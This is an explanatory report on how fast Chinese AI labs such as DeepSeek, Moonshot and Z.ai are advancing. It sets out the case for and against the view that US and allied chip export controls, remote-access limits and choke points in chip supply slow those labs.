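# Chinese frontier AI: how fast it advances and whether other governments can slow it

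## Chinese AI labs, what they need, and what other governments control

Chinese companies' AI models trail the best American ones, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, by months. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used to build and run such models, and several allied governments restrict the machines that make those chips. The official reasons are mostly military. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023), which writes export rules, argued that China wants the chips for AI that would help its military surpass those of the United States and its allies. But commercial labs need the same chips, and researchers and officials disagree about how far outside pressure can slow those labs.

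### How developers build and run a model

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and its Chinese rivals, contains billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer feeds the model a huge body of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), has it predict each next token, and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Post-training then prepares the model for work. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts coding problems or research tasks and the developer adjusts the weights towards whatever led to success. One pre-training run can support several releases. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the Beijing company's flagship as an older model with far more post-training.

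Inference means running the finished model to produce answers. Training and inference both use computing power, or compute, but they place different demands on hardware. A large training run connects thousands of chips for weeks, and the chips must exchange results constantly, so one slow link holds up the rest. Answering a user takes a small group of chips a short time. This helps explain why Chinese chipmakers have done well with inference while struggling with training, as Feng (2026) reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*.

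A developer can also learn from a competitor's stronger model through distillation, in which it sends that model questions and trains its own model on the answers. Zhu Wenjia, a manager of ByteDance's Seed research team, called this the easiest choice for a company that wants a strong model within a few months, but said that Seed had decided against it (reported in Lü Qian 吕倩, 2026, *字节跳动回应国产芯片采用进度*).

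Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough hardware can download and run them. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes these open-weight models from open-source ones, whose developers also release the training data and code. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access. Open weights matter for export policy because a lab cannot recall them once they are published, and because the people who download them supply the chips for inference. An American company can run a Chinese open-weight model on Nvidia chips in Virginia without any chips entering China.

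### The main developers

DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, still holds 81.6% of the Chinese operating company, according to WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of corporate filings. DeepSeek releases open weights under a permissive licence, and its current models are the V4 generation. It has the models but "cannot buy the compute it needs", Shan and Patel (2026) write in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*. DeepSeek is building a data centre in Inner Mongolia and plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips there. In September it planned to use them only for inference, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). By November, Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* that the company also wanted to train its next model on Huawei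 hardware.

Moonshot AI, founded in 2023, makes the Kimi models. It published the weights of its flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot rents cloud compute. It is also hiring people to procure data centres, according to Wu, Denain and Ho's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026), which used vacancies at six companies to infer what each was building. Moonshot is formally a private company, but WireScreen traced its shareholders through funds and partnerships and found that 18 government bodies together held 18.1% of the Beijing business.

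Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University in 2019 and listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Its main models, the GLM series, have open weights, and GLM-5.3 appeared in August. According to Wu and colleagues, Z.ai earned 73.7% of its 2025 revenue from running models on its customers' own infrastructure. Those customers therefore supply the hardware for part of its inference. For the rest, start-ups like Z.ai can rent hardware from domestic cloud providers.

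Those providers include Alibaba and ByteDance, which have run their own data centres for years and also build models. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, develops the Qwen family. On November 16, 2026, it launched Qwen4-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, and kept the weights closed, although its previous flagship had open weights (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, keeps its main Doubao models closed but has released a smaller open-weight series, Seed-OSS. The last full version of Doubao, 2.1, dates from June. ByteDance had planned to release version 2.2 in August but had not done so by early December, according to TMTPost's *豆包死磕“10万亿”*.

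Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, runs a cloud business and develops the Hunyuan models, several of which have open weights. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-July Tencent was one of six Chinese companies behind the most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among models. Its investments may matter as much as its models. WireScreen found that Tencent has invested in all five of the leading independent start-ups: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun.

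### Which inputs a foreign government can reach

Building a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, takes chips, algorithms, data, skilled people, money and electricity. Chips are the easiest of these for a foreign government to control because they are physical objects that must be shipped, and only a few companies can make the best ones. Chinese labs also still depend on American chip designs. Wu and colleagues guess that the labs often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for pre-training large models.

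A lab can rent chips instead of owning them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs. A Chinese lab can do the same in a third country. Export law developed to control shipments, so for a long time it did not cover this kind of remote access. The United States moved to restrict such access in November 2026.

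Algorithms spread through papers, public code and engineers' knowledge, so governments have little control over them. The United States once tried to control model weights, a finished product of algorithms. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export certain weights. BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule and formally removed the weights provision in November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

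Training data seems just as hard to restrict, since so much of it comes from the open internet. But labs increasingly use models to generate it. Lü reported that ByteDance's Seed team thinks leading foreign labs may pre-train on nearly 200 trillion tokens, at least half of them synthetic, and that getting 100 trillion usable synthetic tokens might require generating about 1,000 trillion. If that is roughly right, a shortage of chips would also limit how much training data a lab can produce.

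US law has limited reach over skilled people. An American employer needs a "deemed export" licence before it shows a Chinese national controlled technical data, even inside the United States, according to CSET's *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*. BIS has rarely refused these licences, denying three of 482 in 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. Chinese labs also don't rely much on recruits with long careers abroad. Their job postings ask for 1.6 years of experience on average, compared with 5.5 at American labs, according to a count by Wu and colleagues. Excluding postings that name no figure, the averages are 3.4 and 5.5 years.

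Money for AI is scarcer in China than in the United States, mostly for reasons unrelated to foreign governments. Caixin Global (2026) reported that the rating agency Moody's expects China's leading technology companies to invest $140–165 billion a year in 2026 and 2027, while the six largest American cloud and data-centre companies spend over $785 billion in 2026 alone. The US government can bar Americans from investing in Chinese AI, but founders, Chinese technology groups and state funds already supply much of the capital. Foreign governments have no control over China's electricity supply, because China generates its own.

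### How an export control works

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technology to certain users or places. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, each with a technical description. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and what the buyer will do with it.

The US chip "ban" on China is a licence requirement under which officials review applications with a "presumption of denial", meaning they intend to refuse them. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies this presumption as what actually blocks sales. This makes the control easy to adjust, because a government can keep the requirement and allow more sales by approving more applications. Later US changes to chip sales have partly worked this way.

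The Entity List restricts sales to particular buyers. BIS adds a company when it judges that the company's activities threaten US security or foreign policy, and suppliers then need a licence to sell it goods that they could otherwise sell freely. Huawei, the telecoms and chip company, was added in 2019, and the Chinese chip designer Cambricon in 2022. Of the five start-ups, WireScreen marked only Z.ai as subject to a US restriction list as of February 2025. A great deal of trade can continue after a listing. BIS approved 113 licences for sales to Huawei, worth $61.4 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022). Other agencies keep lists with different legal effects. The Defense Department added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026, but that listing does not by itself require a licence for every export to Alibaba.

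US export controls would achieve little if they applied only within the US, because factories in Asia make most advanced chips. The foreign direct product rule extends the controls to chips made abroad using certain American technology, software or equipment. US law treats such a chip as the "direct product" of that technology, so the seller needs an American licence, even if a factory in Taiwan made the chip to a Chinese customer's design and shipped it straight to China. In August 2020 BIS used this rule to cut Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. Other Chinese companies could still order from TSMC.

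### The chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023

On October 7, 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) shifted from targeting particular companies to targeting China as a whole. It put advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, on the control list, and required licences for items bound for supercomputers or advanced chip production in China (BIS, 2022). The foreign direct product rule now covered advanced computing chips for any Chinese buyer, wherever they were made (DLA Piper, *Semiconductors and supercomputers*, 2022). Americans also needed a licence to help Chinese factories make advanced chips.

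BIS restricted only chips that met both of two thresholds. The first was a score of 4,800 on what US rules now call total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the threshold. The second was a data transfer rate with other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but was legal to sell in China because it transferred data at only 400 gigabytes per second.

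The October 2023 revision closed that gap and brought the A800 under the control by dropping the link-speed test. A TPP of at least 4,800 was now enough by itself to restrict a chip. BIS also restricted data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a high performance density (TPP divided by the area of the chip), so that buyers could not assemble the same computing power from many small, dense chips.

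The chip controls had at first covered only China, and BIS had since added Macau. At the same time as these changes, BIS extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries, including Vietnam and Saudi Arabia, with a presumption of approval for most buyers there. Companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China did not get that presumption, so they could no longer simply order chips through a foreign subsidiary.

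The rules also cover the machines that make chips. The 2022 version was aimed only at the production of processors at the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or finer and two kinds of advanced memory. A companion rule revised these equipment controls in October 2023. When companies complained in their comments that they had too little time to prepare, BIS answered that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key machines and stockpile parts.

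### Choke points outside the United States

Other governments have authority over companies at several steps in chip production. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns. Japan has Tokyo Electron and other makers of equipment for coating, etching and cleaning silicon wafers. Both countries tightened their export rules on chip-making equipment in 2023. In Taiwan, TSMC makes Nvidia's leading chips.

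South Korea's leverage comes from memory chips. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacked beside them to supply data fast enough, and SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market. Huawei was buying HBM from these firms, mainly Samsung, when CSIS published its analysis. The United States restricted HBM exports in December 2024 and applied the foreign direct product rule to the Korean suppliers.

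Washington can therefore use a foreign choke point in two ways. It can require its own licence for any product made with American technology, or it can persuade the other government to act. The second option depends on what that government's law allows, which *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) examines for South Korea, Taiwan and other allies.

### Four meanings of slowing

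People who argue about whether controls "slow" Chinese AI often mean different things by the word. The simplest meaning is that a model comes out later than it would have without the controls. Nobody can observe when it would have come out otherwise, so any such claim rests on an estimate. Doubao 2.2, for example, is more than three months late, but the delay alone isn't enough to establish whether ByteDance lacked chips, chose to build something bigger or lost time to its recent reorganisations.

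The lag is the time by which Chinese models trail the leading American models, so it depends on how fast labs in both countries move. It can grow because American labs speed up, even if Chinese labs keep to their schedule, and it can stay the same if releases slip in both countries.

Controls may instead limit how widely a model is used. A lab might finish a strong model on time and then lack the chips to serve everyone who wants it. Caixin Global (2026) reported that something like this happened in the spring of 2026. Moonshot repeatedly restricted access to Kimi. Z.ai, which had cut sales of its coding subscription to 20% of their earlier level in January, refunded subscribers in April. ByteDance switched off a phone feature of Doubao over the Spring Festival holiday to save chips. Yet by October Moonshot was reporting a score of 65.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of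 coding agents, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Rationing can evidently coexist with a small gap in ability, but the two are related because labs often need the same chips for serving users and for experiments, reinforcement learning and synthetic data.

A permanent ceiling would be a level of ability that Chinese labs could never pass while the controls lasted. This is a much stronger claim than the others, because a lab with too few chips can still reach a given level later by training for longer, waiting for more efficient algorithms or buying better domestic hardware when it arrives. No ceiling has appeared since 2022, as Chinese labs have kept releasing more capable models. Anyone who expects one is predicting that the compute a frontier model requires will keep growing faster than China's supply from every source.

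## The view that outside governments can slow Chinese AI

People who defend export controls usually claim that the controls delay Chinese labs, not that they permanently limit what those labs can build. They argue that each generation of frontier models takes more compute than the last, and that the best chips come from a supply chain that the United States and its allies control and that China can't replace soon. On this view, withholding the chips slows Chinese labs, and the delay grows as frontier models need more compute.

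Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made this case in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. DeepSeek had just released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at step-by-step reasoning, and observers were asking whether export controls had failed. Amodei argued that the controls now mattered more than before. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, so he has an interest in the matter, but think-tank analysts without that interest argue much the same.

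### More compute, better models

Amodei started from scaling laws, the finding that models improve smoothly as developers put more into training them. In his illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. He guessed that better methods cut the cost of reaching each level to about a quarter every year. Amodei expected labs to spend the savings on still better models, and American labs can adopt DeepSeek's tricks too. On this account, better methods help Chinese labs improve their models despite a shortage of chips, but not catch up with American labs.

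Training compute for frontier models has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025). Labs also need chips for research. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for research, not for training or running its public models. A lab with more chips can also serve more customers and reinvest the revenue, so an advantage in compute may compound.

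Amodei thought even a temporary lead could matter a great deal. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027, and thought building it would take millions of chips. If the United States and its allies were the only ones who could get that many, they might use their AI to build better AI and make their lead last.

### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

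Chris McGuire wrote the Council on Foreign Relations analysis. He worked on technology at the National Security Council under President Biden, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. McGuire thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms and electricity, leaving hardware as the only clear American advantage.

In December 2025 he put the best American AI chips at about five times the processing performance of Huawei's best. He used Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans to project that the gap would grow to seventeenfold by the second half of 2027. He attributes much of the gap to the controls. Chinese firms can't order advanced AI chips from TSMC, and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, lacks the equipment to move past the 7-nanometre generation, which Nvidia last used for the A100 in 2020.

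Huawei's stated strategy is to make up for weaker chips by using more of them. McGuire tested this by assuming that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, then 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even then, Huawei would produce only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2% in 2027. *AI and the American Dream*, Feith's (2026) testimony to a Senate committee, cited a similar estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The institute expected Huawei to produce only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

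These percentages compare a year's production and leave out the chips that Chinese labs bought earlier, rent abroad or get from smugglers, so the labs' real disadvantage is smaller. Some people who doubt that China will catch up also disagree that it is falling further behind. Blablová and Rahman found in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Chinese hardware was closing the gap on a range of measures, although Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still relied mainly on Nvidia.

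### Chinese executives on the chip shortage

Supporters of the controls often quote Chinese executives, who have complained about chips for years. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in July 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was the problem and that "money has never been the problem for us." In May 2025 Wang Qi, a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, called the shortage of graphics cards and computing resources the most severe problem. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* cites both remarks.

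ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* translates part of AGI-Next, a summit held in Beijing on January 10, 2026. Lin Junyang, technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said there that American compute might exceed China's by 10 to 100 times. He said OpenAI and others were putting a huge amount of their compute into next-generation research, while his own team used most of its compute to meet delivery requirements. Egypt Independent reported that he put the chance of overtaking the American labs at "below 20 percent" and thought even 20% was very optimistic. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, said the gap with American models might be widening. Yao Shunyu of Tencent named chip production, especially lithography, as a main bottleneck. But he thought it mattered more that China had too few people willing to take risky research bets, a shortage that export controls did not cause.

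The starkest statement, and the least certain, comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang. He met investors in May 2026, and a transcript leaked on July 23, according to Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China's compute bottleneck* (2026). Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reports that, in minutes seen by the Chinese outlet Yicai, Liang attributed every difference with the United States in talent, models and applications to computing power. He also considered Huawei's newest large system comparable to Nvidia's in performance and price, with production capacity as the main constraint. DeepSeek has not confirmed the minutes. In *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, Fan and Li (2026) could not verify the transcript either, but their sources said that DeepSeek had suspended a funding round partly because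 Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments. This makes it more likely that he said something similar.

On November 18, 2026, two days after the United States announced limits on remote access, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on an earnings call that everyone in China now had less advanced compute. He said this would probably affect the training timelines of Tencent's next models, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026).

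The statements are good evidence of a shortage, but weaker evidence that export controls alone caused it. Liang had dismissed money as a problem in 2024, but in the 2026 minutes he also blamed lower investment in China. He said DeepSeek could not afford to train a model as large as the biggest ones even if it spent all its new funding on compute. He was talking to investors, who may have wanted to hear what more money would buy. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* also attributes the labs' shortage to export controls and limited capital. If that is right, lifting the controls would relieve only part of the shortage.

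### Why the effect may come late

A ban on new sales doesn't affect the chips a lab already has, which was Amodei's main explanation for R1. DeepSeek reportedly owned about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, which he guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the major American labs had. Some were H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, and others were H20s, a weaker model that was still legal to sell. If the reports were right that DeepSeek also had H100s, someone must have smuggled them. So a strong Chinese model in January 2025 showed little about how Chinese labs would do once frontier models required much larger clusters. Amodei expected the gap in chips to "grow greatly" with the next generation.

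Huawei had a reserve too. McGuire reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits, for Huawei's Ascend processors in 2023 and 2024. Some of the "Chinese" chips labs have used since then may therefore have come from Taiwan.

The delay argument is reasonable, but unless it comes with a date, almost any result is compatible with it. Amodei did make a more specific prediction. He thought that several companies could make good reasoning models in early 2025 only because reinforcement learning for reasoning was new and still cheap, and that this would "rapidly cease to be true". Nearly two years later, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba all still make such models. A supporter of controls can reply that Chinese labs kept going by using new chips, which they smuggled in or rented abroad, as well as old stock. That would defend the claim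 that compute matters, but it would also mean admitting that the controls, as enforced, did not stop Chinese labs from getting it.

### What China would have had without the controls

Supporters of this view claim that Chinese labs would have advanced faster with free access to chips, so steady improvement in Chinese models doesn't refute the claim. They have tried to estimate how much faster.

In December 2025, the Trump administration decided to allow sales to China of the H200, a Hopper chip with over six times the processing power of the H20. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Demand on that scale was plausible. The Carnegie Endowment cites an Institute for Progress estimate that China would probably buy more than two million over the next year if there were no restrictions.

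Selling China only weakened chips may not slow its AI much either. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) examined the B30A, a chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation intended for China. The B30A was expected to have half the flagship's performance at half the price, so a buyer could get the same computing power for about the same money by ordering twice as many. The US administration declined to allow the sale.

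At Davos in January 2026, Amodei called the H200 decision "crazy" and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'*, 2026). Days later he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay whose proposed remedies included ending sales of chips and chip-making tools to China. He thought this might be the most important single step available. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

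McGuire's estimate depends on Beijing letting companies buy the chips. China had received no H200s by April 2026, and Feith, who favours strict controls, concedes that the Chinese government's resistance may explain this as much as American licensing rules do. McGuire had read an earlier Chinese refusal of H20s as a negotiating tactic. But if Beijing would turn away millions of American chips to protect Huawei, the controls are keeping out fewer chips than he assumed. His estimate is also in years of Chinese chip production, which are not the same as years of progress in models.

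Supporters say China would have built its own chip industry even without controls, in answer to the objection that controls drive it to do so. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2025) points to Chinese industrial plans from 2015, years before the United States began to restrict chips. Feith adds that China came to dominate or master solar power, batteries and high-speed rail without facing comparable American controls. Supporters think selling China better tools would only speed up the work.

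### What the view predicts

If compute is the bottleneck and the controls restrict it, Chinese labs should take longer between releases and have to ration their services. Their models should also fall further behind American ones as old chips lose their value and frontier models need more compute.

Rationing is the weakest of these tests. DeepSeek's service was down for nearly 12 hours in late March 2026 amid a severe compute shortage, according to Caixin Global, but a sudden rise in demand can overload even a company with plenty of chips. McGuire himself notes that Nvidia can barely keep up with American demand. Longer intervals, such as the delay to Doubao 2.2, are ambiguous too. A lag that widened for several years would be much harder to attribute to other causes, while a lag that stayed the same as the gap in compute grew would be strong evidence against the view.

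Some of the burden on Chinese labs may not appear in any of these measures. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after a major AI conference in Shanghai, described the shortage as "a managed condition rather than a crisis". Labs had reorganised around it, and part of the burden was the time their engineers spent adapting models to domestic chips.

The limits on remote access should make 2027 a better test than earlier years, but American labs are cracking down on distillation at the same time. CNBC reported that the two together could widen the gap through 2027 (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). If the gap does widen, it will be hard to say how much of the change came from the limits on chips.

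### The weakest premise: that governments will withhold the chips

Supporters worry more about whether governments will create a shortage of compute than about whether one would slow China. Feith told the Senate in June 2026 that the American advantage "is not self-executing", and he spent much of his testimony on how it was slipping.

Smuggling was one of them. Amodei had argued in 2025 that smugglers might hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, and that a million chips might be physically difficult to move. Feith cited an estimate that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a median of about 660,000, roughly a third of China's total compute. H100-equivalents measure performance, not the number of chips, but the estimate is close to the scale that Amodei had thought might be difficult to smuggle.

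Washington also reversed some of its own controls. It blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. In May 2025 it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule without replacing it, which apparently left Chinese companies' subsidiaries in places like Malaysia free to buy servers with Blackwell chips. BIS did not issue guidance against this until May 31, 2026. After Beijing threatened retaliation, the administration shelved a rule that would have extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half-owned by a listed firm. Dutch and Japanese suppliers kept selling China chip-making equipment, which Feith thinks may matter more than the chips themselves because it would let China make its own.

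He and others therefore want Congress to put the controls into law. FDD Action (2026) argued that controls based only on executive action are open to waivers and political bargaining, and that Beijing can treat every summit as a chance to unwind them. One bill Feith supports, the AI Overwatch Act, would limit exports of the most capable chips and require the Commerce Department to notify Congress before approving sensitive licences. The MATCH Act would press allies to match American limits on chip-making equipment, and the Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to build in ways to detect diversion. On November 29, 2026, Michael McCaul, a Republican member of the House, said he expected chip-control legislation to have bipartisan support in the next Congress.

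## The view that pressure from outside fails or backfires

Critics of export controls usually argue that Chinese companies adapt to the pressure or that governments are aiming at the wrong target, and seldom that chips don't matter. Some think scarcity makes labs more efficient. Others say that controls give Huawei a captive market, that knowledge crosses borders anyway, or that countries gain power by using AI widely, whether or not they have the best model. Few people hold all of these positions. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution accepts parts of each, but he supported controls on the most advanced chips in his *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026) to a House committee.

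Most supporters of export controls claim only that the controls will delay China's AI progress, but critics sometimes argue against the stronger claim that they will stop it. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), an expert comment, argued that hardware controls alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI further. Most supporters can accept that. To refute them, a critic has to show that the delay is negligible or that China ends up stronger because of it.

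### Scarcity and efficiency

A lab that can't buy more chips has to get more out of the ones it has. The low training cost DeepSeek reported for V3 made this argument famous, but DeepSeek's methods are better evidence for it than the cost.

Chan describes several methods Chinese labs use to reduce the computation and memory their models need. The labs rely heavily on mixture-of-experts designs, which divide a model into many sub-networks and use only a few for each token. DeepSeek reduced the computation needed for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones, and Z.ai adopted its method. Moonshot built its Kimi K2 Thinking model to run with 4-bit numbers, so its weights need about a quarter of the memory that 16-bit weights would. American labs use such methods too, but Chan thinks they are much more central to Chinese research, "largely out of necessity".

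Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who worked on the open Olmo models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, went further in July 2026, calling Chinese labs "far more capital efficient" than American ones. His main example was Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time. Moonshot said its new architecture and training methods together gave K3 about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of Kimi K2. Lambert judged that K3 had cut Chinese labs' lag behind American ones from six to nine months, a disputed estimate, to perhaps three to five.

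All this explains how a lab can build a good model with few chips, but it doesn't show that the lab would have done worse with more. What a lab can train depends roughly on its efficiency multiplied by its compute. If controls cut a lab's compute to a fifth, the lab breaks even only if the shortage makes it five times as efficient as it would otherwise have been. Moonshot's figure compares K3 with an older Moonshot model, and nobody knows how efficient K3 would have been if the company had had plenty of chips.

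Lambert would reply that efficiency lasts. He argues that if Chinese labs really have an advantage in it, they could build stronger models than anyone else. But he also offers less flattering explanations for their low spending. Catching up is cheaper than inventing the next method, Chinese researchers may be paid less, and labs with fewer users can devote more of their chips to training. He had also heard that some labs were getting useful amounts of compute by getting around the controls. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips and distilled American models to build K3, which Nvidia's chief executive disputed. If the official was right about the chips, Moonshot built K3 partly by evading the controls, and efficiency doesn't fully explain its success.

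Chan himself does not think scarcity has helped Chinese labs overall. He told Congress that the controls had slowed China's AI in the near term.

### A protected market for Huawei

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the best-known defender of chip sales to China. In remarks prepared for a House interview on December 1, 2026, he argued that shutting out American suppliers could give Huawei a protected market in which to expand and spread its technical standards. He compared this to losing the lead in 5G mobile networks, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). But he accepts some limits. Two days later, in his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to a Senate committee, he said that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country.

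Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, explained how outside pressure can backfire in an interview, *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* (Wang, 2025). Many Chinese companies would rather buy from Nvidia, partly because their developers are used to CUDA, its programming platform. If they can't, they buy from Huawei, which gains customers and can reinvest the revenue in better chips, so Nvidia's advantage shrinks over time.

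Huang has an obvious interest in the argument. He has valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion, though licensed H200 chips for Chinese customers made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 26. At the Senate hearing, Elizabeth Warren accused him of boosting profits by putting national security at risk (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). His credibility has also suffered, because he used to say with certainty that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China, but in nearly 12 hours of House questioning he mostly said that he did not recall or did not know (CBS News, *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*, 2026). However, Ding and Chan, who do not sell chips, make much the same economic argument.

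White House officials turned this view into policy. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the administration's AI adviser in 2025, blamed overly strict controls for helping Huawei and thought China was at most two years behind the United States in chip design, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House crypto and AI adviser warns China catching up*. He wanted American companies to take market share from Huawei by selling China older chips, but not the best ones, as Lowe (2025) reported in *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*.

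The December 2025 decision to allow H200 sales tested that plan. Within days Sacks said "They're rejecting our chips", according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). He believed Beijing wanted to prop up Huawei and had worked out what Washington was doing. Some H200s eventually reached Chinese customers, but Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge on the chips in the first half of its 2027 financial year and said Chinese restrictions had kept it from selling as many as its licences allowed.

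This is a problem for Huang's argument, because lifting the American controls won't open the Chinese market if Beijing itself protects that market for Huawei. Chan's account suggests a reply, that the controls made Beijing so protective. He says China had wanted its own chip industry for decades, but the American measures against Huawei and then the rules of 2022 and 2023 pushed the effort "into high gear". CSIS's *Export Controls* also holds that the controls led China to speed up its drive for self-sufficiency, and opposes expanding them. But if Chan is right, it may be too late for a change in American policy to reverse what the controls caused.

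Chan also points out that Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, and that Chinese suppliers had 41% in 2025. The backfire is smaller than these figures suggest, because barring the leading seller raises its rivals' share even if they make no more chips than before.

Chinese state media also make the self-reliance argument. In the Global Times, Tao quoted an industry analyst, Ma Jihua, who said a long halt in Nvidia's shipments could speed up the shift to domestic chips. State media have reason to play down any damage, so their own experts' admissions of it are more telling. Another analyst, Xiang Ligang, said the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time". The Chinese Commerce Ministry firmly opposed the November limits on remote access. The ministry would have little reason to object to a measure that only helped China, although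 a government can dislike a policy's immediate effects and still expect to gain from it later.

The strength of this argument depends on how long the controls hold China back. In late 2025 the Carnegie Endowment reported that Huawei did not expect to make a chip matching the H200, which Nvidia released in 2024, until late 2027. Production is a bigger obstacle than design, and Chan doesn't expect Chinese chips to match the best American ones individually for the foreseeable future. Denying China plentiful compute for ten years might be worth a stronger Huawei at the end, but a two-year delay probably wouldn't be. In his 5G comparison, Huang assumes a long contest over who supplies the world's infrastructure. Someone who expects AI to become decisive within a few years, as Amodei does, will care much less about Huawei's position in the 2030s.

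### Ideas and open models cross borders

Lambert traces an idea that went from a paper to a flagship model in less than two years and benefited both American and Chinese developers. Researchers introduced Gated Delta Networks, an alternative to standard attention that needs less compute, in late 2024. Related designs then appeared in Lambert's own Olmo Hybrid model, Alibaba's Qwen models, Nvidia's Nemotron and Kimi K3. Researchers are just as hard to separate by nationality. Chan notes that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022.

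Open-weight models spread even more easily than papers. *6 months to live for open models* (Lambert, 2026) argues that "there is no stopping the open-source ecosystem". If the United States banned a Chinese model that remained legal elsewhere, criminals could still get it. Lambert thinks only a global agreement could cap what open models can do, and governments are far from reaching one.

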